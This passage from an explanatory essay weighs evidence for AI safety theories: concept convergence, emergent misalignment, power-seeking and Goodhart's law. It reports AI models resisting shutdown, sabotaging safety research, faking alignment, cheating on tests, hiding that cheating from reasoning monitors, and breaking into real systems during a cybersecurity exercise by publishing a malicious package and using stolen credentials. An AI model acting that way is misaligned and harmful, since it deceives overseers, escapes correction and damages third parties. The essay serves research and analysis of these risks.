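4. The concept keeps guiding it under pressure, such as further training or a search for extreme results.

If someone gives these steps probabilities of 90%, 60%, 50% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has a probability of 13.5%. Proof that all capable systems share our concepts of objects would raise that only to 15%. Most of the evidence for convergence concerns objects, so more evidence of that kind can't raise the probability much.

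Wentworth's original claim covers what he calls the "inputs to human values", meaning the things people care about, but it doesn't cover goodness. He was later at least 85% confident that these inputs are natural abstractions, but less sure about human values themselves, because values differ so much between cultures. In the discussion of his 2021 post, a commenter argued that a concept of trees depends mostly on trees, while a concept of justice also depends on the instincts that evolution happened to give a social primate. Intelligent insects that lived in colonies might have a very different concept of justice.

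Today's language models can learn a concept of goodness more easily, because they learn to predict what people write, and people often write about right and wrong. The same commenter noted that an otherwise unnatural concept can become natural if influential agents use it. That makes a humanlike concept of goodness fairly likely in models trained on human text, even if aliens would never form one. But models can also learn similar concepts from that text, such as what people praise or what a rater will approve of, and these agree with goodness in most ordinary cases.

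A system can understand a concept without caring about it, just as a con artist needs an excellent understanding of honesty. *Convergence of abstractions* describes the hope that developers could take a model that represents human values accurately and build a simpler system around it that uses this representation as its target, but calls this "far from a sufficient plan". One difficulty is that developers may hit the wrong target. If they reward whatever human raters approve of, for example, they may end up with a system that cares about approval instead of human values.

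### Bad training that spreads

A 2025 experiment provided some of the best evidence on what training does to a model's motives. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. The model then gave harmful answers, including proposals that AI enslave humans, about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no harmful answers to those questions. Researchers call this spread of harmful behavior from narrow training emergent misalignment.

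In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The code was the same, but the harmful answers didn't appear. Those answers apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same effect using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports instead of code, and some of their models gave harmful answers up to 40% of the time. Anna Soligo and colleagues found a direction in one model's internal activity that was associated with the harmful behavior. Removing that direction also greatly reduced the behavior in versions of the model that had been through different harmful training. This result does well on the first check, because a measurement from one kind of training predicted how to change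 the results of another. But all the versions came from the same original model, so the result shows what that model had learned, not that every mind would learn it.

These findings bear on whether models have a concept of goodness and whether it guides them. They suggest that the model groups many kinds of bad conduct together, roughly as a person would. This is encouraging evidence that models have the concept, but it also means that a little bad training in one area can change how the model behaves in many others.

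Another explanation is that the model has learned to play a villain. Researchers at OpenAI found an internal feature that controlled much of the effect and was most active on text about morally questionable characters. They also largely reversed the damage with a few hundred harmless examples. Villains are common in human writing, so this explanation doesn't require a concept of goodness that a system trained on other data would share.

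### Whether good training spreads too

If one kind of bad conduct brings others, one kind of good conduct might too. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Misbehavior fell to about zero on one test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic has written for Claude also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score there, but not its results in separate audits.

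This is evidence that training can get a concept of good conduct to guide a model in new situations. It also shows how easily a test could mislead a developer, because the model that had practiced on similar cases looked better on the test without behaving better elsewhere. But Anthropic's Jack Lindsey later wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

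The effects of bad training may seem to spread more easily than those of good training partly because of where the models start. A rise from no harmful answers to 20% is easy to notice, but a model that already behaves well 98% of the time has little room to improve, and its remaining failures are probably the hardest to fix.

Researchers have run fewer direct tests of whether good conduct holds up under pressure. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks and trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating worked. Once it learned to cheat, it also sometimes tried to sabotage safety research and pretended to be better aligned than it was. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. When the researchers told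 the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared. A system with good motives could therefore lose them during later training, and developers who tested it only in conversation might not notice.

Pressure can also come from the system's own search for the best result. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* mentions Claude Opus 3, an older model that some people think found a general concept of goodness. Its concept might match ours in everyday cases, as the classifiers' concept of an apple does, but differ from ours once a powerful system optimizes for it. Researchers could test for this by searching for plans that the model rates as exceptionally good and asking people to judge them. If the model's concept is close to ours, people should be able to see what is good about those plans, just as they could see the mountain in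 the altered cloud. If it isn't, some of the plans should look pointless or harmful.

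## Work through two safety theories: power-seeking and Goodhart's law

When a system searches for the plans that a model rates most highly, the rating becomes a target. Goodhart's law suggests that the rating will then stop tracking what people value. Instrumental convergence suggests that many of the top-rated plans will involve staying switched on and gathering resources, whatever goal the ratings are based on. If both are right, a capable system could go wrong and then be hard to stop. People defend both theories with examples from several fields, so each theory needs all four checks.

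### Three versions of instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea in 2012. He argued that some things, such as survival and resources, would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

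That "therefore" joins two claims, and the argument for catastrophe needs one more. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates them:

- Usefulness: having certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic pursuit: they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently, if they succeeded.

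Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Evidence that power is useful is easy to find, but we can learn little from it about whether an agent would take power at everyone else's expense.

Defenders offer five main lines of evidence: organisms, firms, states, a mathematical theorem and tests of language models.

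### Organisms, firms and states

Animals that made no effort to survive left few descendants. Natural selection would therefore have produced animals that try to stay alive even if none of them understood that staying alive helps with other goals. Markets and wars select in a similar way, since firms that ignore revenue usually close and many states that neglected their defenses were conquered by their neighbors. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what agents with almost any goal have reason to do, and surviving animals, firms and states would look much the same if it were false.

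As Hendrycks argues, selection could still act on AI systems if companies keep and copy the ones that compete best. But that is a different mechanism with different predictions. Developers mostly select models for being useful, and a model that fought its own shutdown would usually be less useful.

The example of states also doesn't establish the catastrophic claim. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without wiping out all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about their people.

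Some people also use evolution to argue that training an AI system for one goal might produce a system with a different one. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. The AI researcher Quintin Pope criticized this analogy in 2023. He argued that evolution could adjust only the genes that set up the brain's learning rules and basic rewards. People then learned most of what they knew and wanted during their lifetimes, and nearly all of that learning was lost when they died. Developers, by contrast, adjust the network itself, millions of times, and can watch how its behavior changes. Pope thinks a person's upbringing is a better comparison. He adds that people today formed their values while growing up in a world with contraception, not on the savanna.

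Defenders can reply that developers don't fully control what a network learns either, as emergent misalignment shows, and that AI agents may soon learn a lot after deployment, when nobody is adjusting them directly. Both replies are reasonable, but they rest on facts about AI, and once someone has those facts, human evolution adds little. It is still useful as proof that selecting for one thing can produce an agent that wants another, but few people dispute that.

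### What the theorem proves

The theorem comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). In a simple case, an agent can accept shutdown or go to any of three places and stay there. It maximizes only its average reward over unlimited time, so its best policy is to end up wherever the reward is highest. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to shutdown and the three places. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so avoiding it is optimal in the other 18, or 75%.

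The general proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes shutdown the best option, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other places makes that place the best option. So at least half of all assignments favor staying on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three-quarters for an example like the one above, and suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

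Turner and colleagues assume that the agent acts optimally in a world with a finite number of states, and they give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight. They acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, which makes some rearrangements more likely than others. They also say that nobody yet understands formally when agents that seek power, in the sense of keeping options open, would disempower anyone else.

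Thorstad shows that the conclusion depends heavily on how states are counted. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 places to stay and the outside world has three, then 97% of assignments favor Dreamland. By the same reasoning, most AI systems would choose to go there and stay forever. A defender could rightly reply that an intelligent agent would see 97 ways of counting sheep as roughly the same outcome, but would then be conceding that we can't infer what an agent will want from the number of states.

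Thorstad also raises an objection about luck. Someone might prefer helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. If he also considers blackmailing or murdering her, most rearrangements of his values over the four options favor a crime, but he is no likelier to commit one. For an AI, such rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them.

In a second theorem, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what would happen if nobody pressed its shutdown button will try to prevent people from pressing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proof but questions the condition that the agent cares only about the effects of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. An agent that does care about the interference itself could want to keep working and still leave the button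 alone.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the claim about pursuit more directly. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would gain her a fortune. For every set of desires that favors one act, a mirror-image set favors the other just as strongly.

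With three or more acts, a bias appears. Sia values an act by averaging over its possible outcomes, and averaging pulls extreme values toward the middle. If the spread of her values for single outcomes is 1, the spread for an act is

spread = √(sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes)

An act with a certain outcome has a spread of 1, while an even gamble over four outcomes has a spread of 0.5. The certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. He also finds biases toward keeping her current desires and toward acts that leave her more choices later, which agrees with part of Turner and colleagues' result. But he finds no general bias toward survival, resources or self-improvement.

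Even the bias toward keeping desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that the whole argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

Some people have objected to Gallow that acquiring resources would have few downsides for a superintelligence. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so the objection already assumes something about Sia's desires. This is a good answer, but his results are less comforting than they may look. If one of Sia's two options is to disempower humanity, a 50% chance that she prefers it is terrifying. Most of the danger in his model comes from her random desires, not from instrumental reasoning, and whether training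 produces anything like random desires is an empirical question.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he concludes that the claim may not predict much, because people often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power until they know its goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Almost no existing system has such a chance, so tests on today's models provide little evidence about the most important case.

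### Models that avoid shutdown

The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of math problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 managed to continue 88% to 95% of the time. When asked to comply with shutdown, o3 continued 2% of the time, GPT-5 never did, and Grok 4 did 72% of the time. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time.

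Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since the models had been told both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown. When they told three models that shutdown took priority and explained exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. The models still didn't resist when told that a newer model would replace them. When the researchers asked for shutdown only after the model had finished its problems, every model complied every time. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted then too, so this is good evidence that these models were trying to finish a task.

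Some critics replied that instrumental convergence predicts exactly this, since a system that avoids shutdown to finish its work is treating survival as a means. They are right, and the Palisade researchers never claimed to have found a survival drive. But the theory is consistent with both a model that resists shutdown and one that obeys a clear instruction, because Omohundro's drives appear only if nobody counteracts them.

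Two newer benchmarks put less pressure on the models. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control or taking another team's budget. A program checked the state of the computer afterward, so nobody had to interpret the models' motives. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or about 5%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases. Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by about 16 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

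Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had seven models administer a Linux computer and looked for signs of power-seeking, such as unneeded privileges, hoarded resources and hidden actions. After correcting for false positives from the AI judges, they estimated power-seeking rates between zero and about 5%. The judges caught every case when the models were explicitly prompted to seek power, so the low rates don't simply reflect a failure to detect it. But real opportunities for power may be rare in system administration, and the models may have suspected they were being tested.

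The tests count different behaviors in different situations, so the gap between 95% and 5% doesn't mean that one group measured wrongly. But a defender of the theory who quotes only the higher number has chosen the setting that suits it.

### Three lines that are less than three

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) makes a typical appeal to agreement. It cites "three independent lines of evaluation" from different organizations: Palisade's shutdown tests, tests in which models blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them, and Apollo Research's tests of whether OpenAI's o1 would scheme.

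The organizations and methods differ, which protects against a coding error or a careless judge. But every line of evidence uses language models that learned from human writing, which is full of people and fictional machines trying to stay alive. In each, researchers invented a situation in which the model would gain by misbehaving. The paper notes that the designers of the blackmail tests had deliberately removed less harmful options.

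In another study, models acted to keep *other* models running. Researchers at the University of California suggested that the models may be copying patterns from human data, possibly including an instinct to protect others (Fortune, 2026). Copying explains this result better than instrumental convergence does, because a model has no obvious instrumental reason to save another model. If copying also contributes to the other results, the three lines of evidence belong in one group.

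### Power-seeking or recklessness?

The most serious recent evidence comes from accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", on a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them.

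Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It tried to get an email account, but signing up required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. That didn't work, but it found a free email provider, opened an account on the public repository that supplies most Python software, and uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

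The power-seeking theory predicts that an agent will seek resources such as money, accounts, credentials and access. The model also sought them for the predicted reason, as means to a goal that had nothing to do with power. This is better support for the claim that agents will pursue such resources than any analogy with wolves or states.

The evidence fits the stronger claim poorly. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. In some cases the models tried to stop, and the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems only after it had failed to abort its task. An agent that valued continued operation or lasting power would have had reason to keep going and hold on to what it had gained.

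Anthropic instead blames recklessness and biased reasoning. Mythos 5 kept stating that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A different, internal model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, but it continued in most reruns.

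Suppose someone thinks that recklessness and a general drive for power are equally likely explanations. She expects an investigation to find no goals beyond the task 90% of the time if the cause is recklessness, and 30% of the time if it is a drive for power, since that drive might not be visible in one exercise. The finding raises her probability for recklessness from 50% to 75%. She should make this increase a little smaller because Anthropic was investigating its own models and had already revised its account once. In July it had said that Claude apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. METR has agreed to conduct an independent investigation.

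Recklessness is still worrying because a model that will take over real accounts to win an exercise might do far more damage in pursuit of a bigger task. But the two explanations call for different tests. If recklessness is the problem, a model should behave much better when it has an honest way to finish or permission to give up.

### The audit of power-seeking

To see how much the grouping matters, suppose a listener starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and gives each of the five lines a likelihood ratio of 3, as in the hoarding example. If she treated the lines as independent, she would again reach 96%.

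However, these lines of evidence form only two groups. The evidence from organisms, firms and states depends on the assumption that competition for survival resembles AI training. The theorem depends on the assumption that future systems will pursue one goal with little else to restrain them, and so do the tests of language models, because their designers built situations much like the theorem's. Counting each group once gives a ratio of 9, odds of 9 to 9, and a probability of 50%.

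Even a ratio of 3 is generous for the catastrophic claim, since most of the evidence concerns milder behavior. With a ratio of 1.5 for each group, the listener would end at 20%. These ratios are illustrative, but anyone who prefers the 96% figure has to explain why the five lines of evidence could not all mislead her for the same one or two reasons.

| Check | AI agents will often seek means such as access and continued operation | AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity |
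|---|---|---|
| Does one field predict another? | Not across fields | No |
| Did it have few chances to fit? | Partly, in tests with scoring rules fixed in advance | No, since both resistance and obedience can count as a fit |
| Is the evidence free of a serious shared error? | Partly, because the models share human text | No |
| Does it rule out other mechanisms? | Partly, since a survival drive explains the shutdown tests badly | No, since recklessness fits the incidents better |

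### Goodhart's law from banks to schools

Charles Goodhart stated his law in 1975, when he was an adviser at the Bank of England. British economists had found fairly stable relationships between the quantity of money, interest rates and incomes, but these relationships broke down when the authorities tried to use them to steer the economy. Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The targets that the government set from 1980 for a broad measure of money were a better example, because the measure grew far faster than planned while inflation fell.

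The psychologist Donald Campbell described the same problem in social statistics at about the same time, and schools have since provided some of the best data. Daniel Koretz and colleagues (1991) studied a school district that replaced its standardized test. Third graders' average mathematics score fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years as teachers got used to the new test. The researchers then gave the old test to some of the later students, who scored about half a school year lower on it than earlier students had, so the district's improvement was limited to the test it was using at the time.

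Some teachers went further and cheated. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) looked for suspicious answer patterns in Chicago and estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. Fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they cheated.

AI developers have a similar problem with reward models, which are networks that learn from people's ratings to predict which answers they will like. Developers then train a language model to score well on those predictions, because using them costs less than asking people every time. This training turns the score, which is a measure of human approval, into a target.

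### Four mechanisms under one name

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that the name covers at least four different failures:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | The top school in one year's results was partly lucky | More measurements |
| Extremal | The measure stops working far from ordinary cases | A reward model scores answers unlike any it learned from | Limits on optimization |
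| Causal | Changing the measure doesn't change what it used to track | Practicing a test's format raises scores but not knowledge | Acting on the real cause |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims manipulates the measure | A teacher corrects students' answer sheets | Audits and secrecy |

The examples are simplified, and real cases often mix several variants. The differences matter because the mechanisms lead to different predictions. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 units above average will then have a true quality 2 units above average, on average, and one that scores 6 units above will average 3. The score overstates how good the answer is, but choosing a higher score always improves the expected quality, so regressional errors of this kind can never make further optimization harmful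 on average.

A rare flaw in scoring can make a larger search produce a worse answer. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 triggers a bug and gets a perfect score whatever its quality. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers will almost always avoid the bug, and the chosen answer will be about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 100,000 will almost certainly get an answer with the bug, which will be no better than average.

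So a drop in true quality, unlike a mere gap between the score and true quality, is evidence of something beyond regressional error. The popular version of the law, "a measure that becomes a target gets worse," is easy to confirm because either result fits it.

### Curves that rise and then fall

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings would have been too expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first, but with enough optimization it often fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

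When the language model generated n answers and kept the one that scored highest, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, and α and β are fitted constants. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The best of 10 answers then has a gold score of about 0.9, the best of 1,400 reaches the peak of 1.25, and the best of 24 million drops to 0.8. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and with bigger reward models it took more optimization before the gold score fell.

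These models are small and old by today's standards, and the gold standard was a neural network. But Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found similar curves in 2024 with methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues suspected that extremal failures caused most of the decline. This fits the arithmetic above, since independent bell-curve errors would not have produced a decline.

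Theorists have since worked out more precisely when optimization fails. Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022) called a measure hackable if some change in behavior raises the measure while lowering the true reward. They proved that if an agent may choose any behavior, including random mixtures, almost every imperfect measure is hackable, with only trivial exceptions such as a measure that never changes. The theorem shows that such a change in behavior exists, but it doesn't show that training will produce it.

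Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a standard safeguard, penalizing a model for straying from its original behavior. If the reward model's errors are independent of quality and very large errors are extremely rare, true quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens. If large errors are more common, as with the bug, a model can earn an enormous score while staying close to its original behavior and becoming no more useful. The reward models they examined seemed to have the safer kind of error. That is evidence against the most alarming prediction for those models, but the theorem that quality keeps rising also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which may not be true of real errors.

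### Measurements of reward hacking

Newer models often learn from automatic tests instead of predicted approval, and some have learned to pass the tests without doing the work. METR reported in June 2025 that o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks, for example by tampering with the timer that measured its program's speed. On a broader set of mostly software tasks, it cheated in less than 1% of attempts. The research tasks let models see more of the scoring code, which may explain much of the difference.

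ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini released that October, makes cheating easy to recognize. They altered programming tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by violating those instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version.

The 2026 results suggest that this problem is more common than power-seeking, at least in ordinary work. Azarm and colleagues found that gaming the task was a more pronounced failure than anything they counted as power-seeking. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic built an exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time.

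OpenAI researchers found a less obvious case in 2025. They could often catch a model cheating by reading its written reasoning, so they tried penalizing reasoning that mentioned cheating. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Using the written reasoning as a training target had made it a less reliable measure of cheating.

### Which predictions carry over

One prediction does carry over from schools to AI. If people train for a measure, scores on it should rise more than scores on another measure of the same thing that nobody trained for. Koretz and colleagues saw this with the old test, and Gao and colleagues saw it with the gold standard. Kutasov and colleagues' results with Claude also fit, since training on cases like those in a test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. AI developers could have learned from schools to keep some tests out of training.

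The size of the gap doesn't carry over from one field to another. Nobody can calculate α or β from school records, or use α and β to predict how fast a monetary target will fail.

In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests, stressing the stakes had little effect on whether models took shortcuts, while blocking the honest route had a large effect. This seems to contradict another plausible prediction, that models would take more shortcuts when users stressed the stakes, just as Chicago's teachers cheated more when their incentives changed. A teacher may fear for her job, but a sentence in a prompt isn't the same kind of incentive, and the pressure that shaped the model came earlier, during training.

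Goodhart's law also has exceptions, and its defenders rarely collect them, so their examples can't show how often targeting a measure ruins it. Since the 1990s many central banks have targeted inflation itself, and the inflation statistics have remained useful, partly because separate agencies compile them. A proof checker is an even clearer exception. However hard mathematicians train a model to produce proofs that pass, a proof that passes is still valid, provided that the checker works and the theorem is stated correctly.

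| Check | Goodhart's law |
|---|---|
| Does one field predict another? | Partly: the gap on untrained measures carries over, but its size does not |
| Did it have few chances to fit? | No for the popular version, mostly yes for the measured curves |
| Is the evidence free of a serious shared error? | Mostly, because banks, schools and AI labs use different data and methods |
| Does it rule out other mechanisms? | No, because at least four mechanisms produce a gap |

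Goodhart's law does better than power-seeking on the first and third checks. Researchers have also measured the effect directly in AI systems, which is more useful than distant analogies. Someone who had never heard of British monetary policy should be almost as confident that models will exploit flawed rewards.

### Confidence and caution

A listener who leaves the catastrophic version of power-seeking at 20% thinks it is probably false. She may still want to guard against it. Suppose that if the theory is true, there is a 1% chance this year of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and that a precaution would halve that chance. The expected saving is

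0.20 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

If the precaution costs $100 million, it is an excellent purchase, because it would break even at a probability of 2%. Demanding proof before acting would therefore be a mistake, as it would be with fire insurance.

If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the precaution breaks even at a probability of 0.2%. Higher stakes can justify acting or investigating at a lower probability, but they don't make the theory more likely to be true. Her 20% estimate came from theorems, shutdown tests and incident reports, none of which changes with the size of the damage.

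People who confuse how likely a theory is with how much is at stake can err in either direction. Some raise their confidence because the outcome would be terrible, and so count its severity twice when they weigh precautions. Others see that the evidence is modest and conclude that nothing needs doing. Large stakes also don't excuse a careless estimate of the probability. If the imagined loss is big enough, even a one-in-a-billion theory would seem to justify any precaution, including ones that carry serious risks of their own.

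Thorstad argues that technical methods for making agents accept shutdown impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and whether that loss is justified depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown and what would cause them to. Other measures sacrifice less and work under several theories at once. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That precaution would have protected the outside systems whether the model sought power, acted recklessly or had learned to game its tests.
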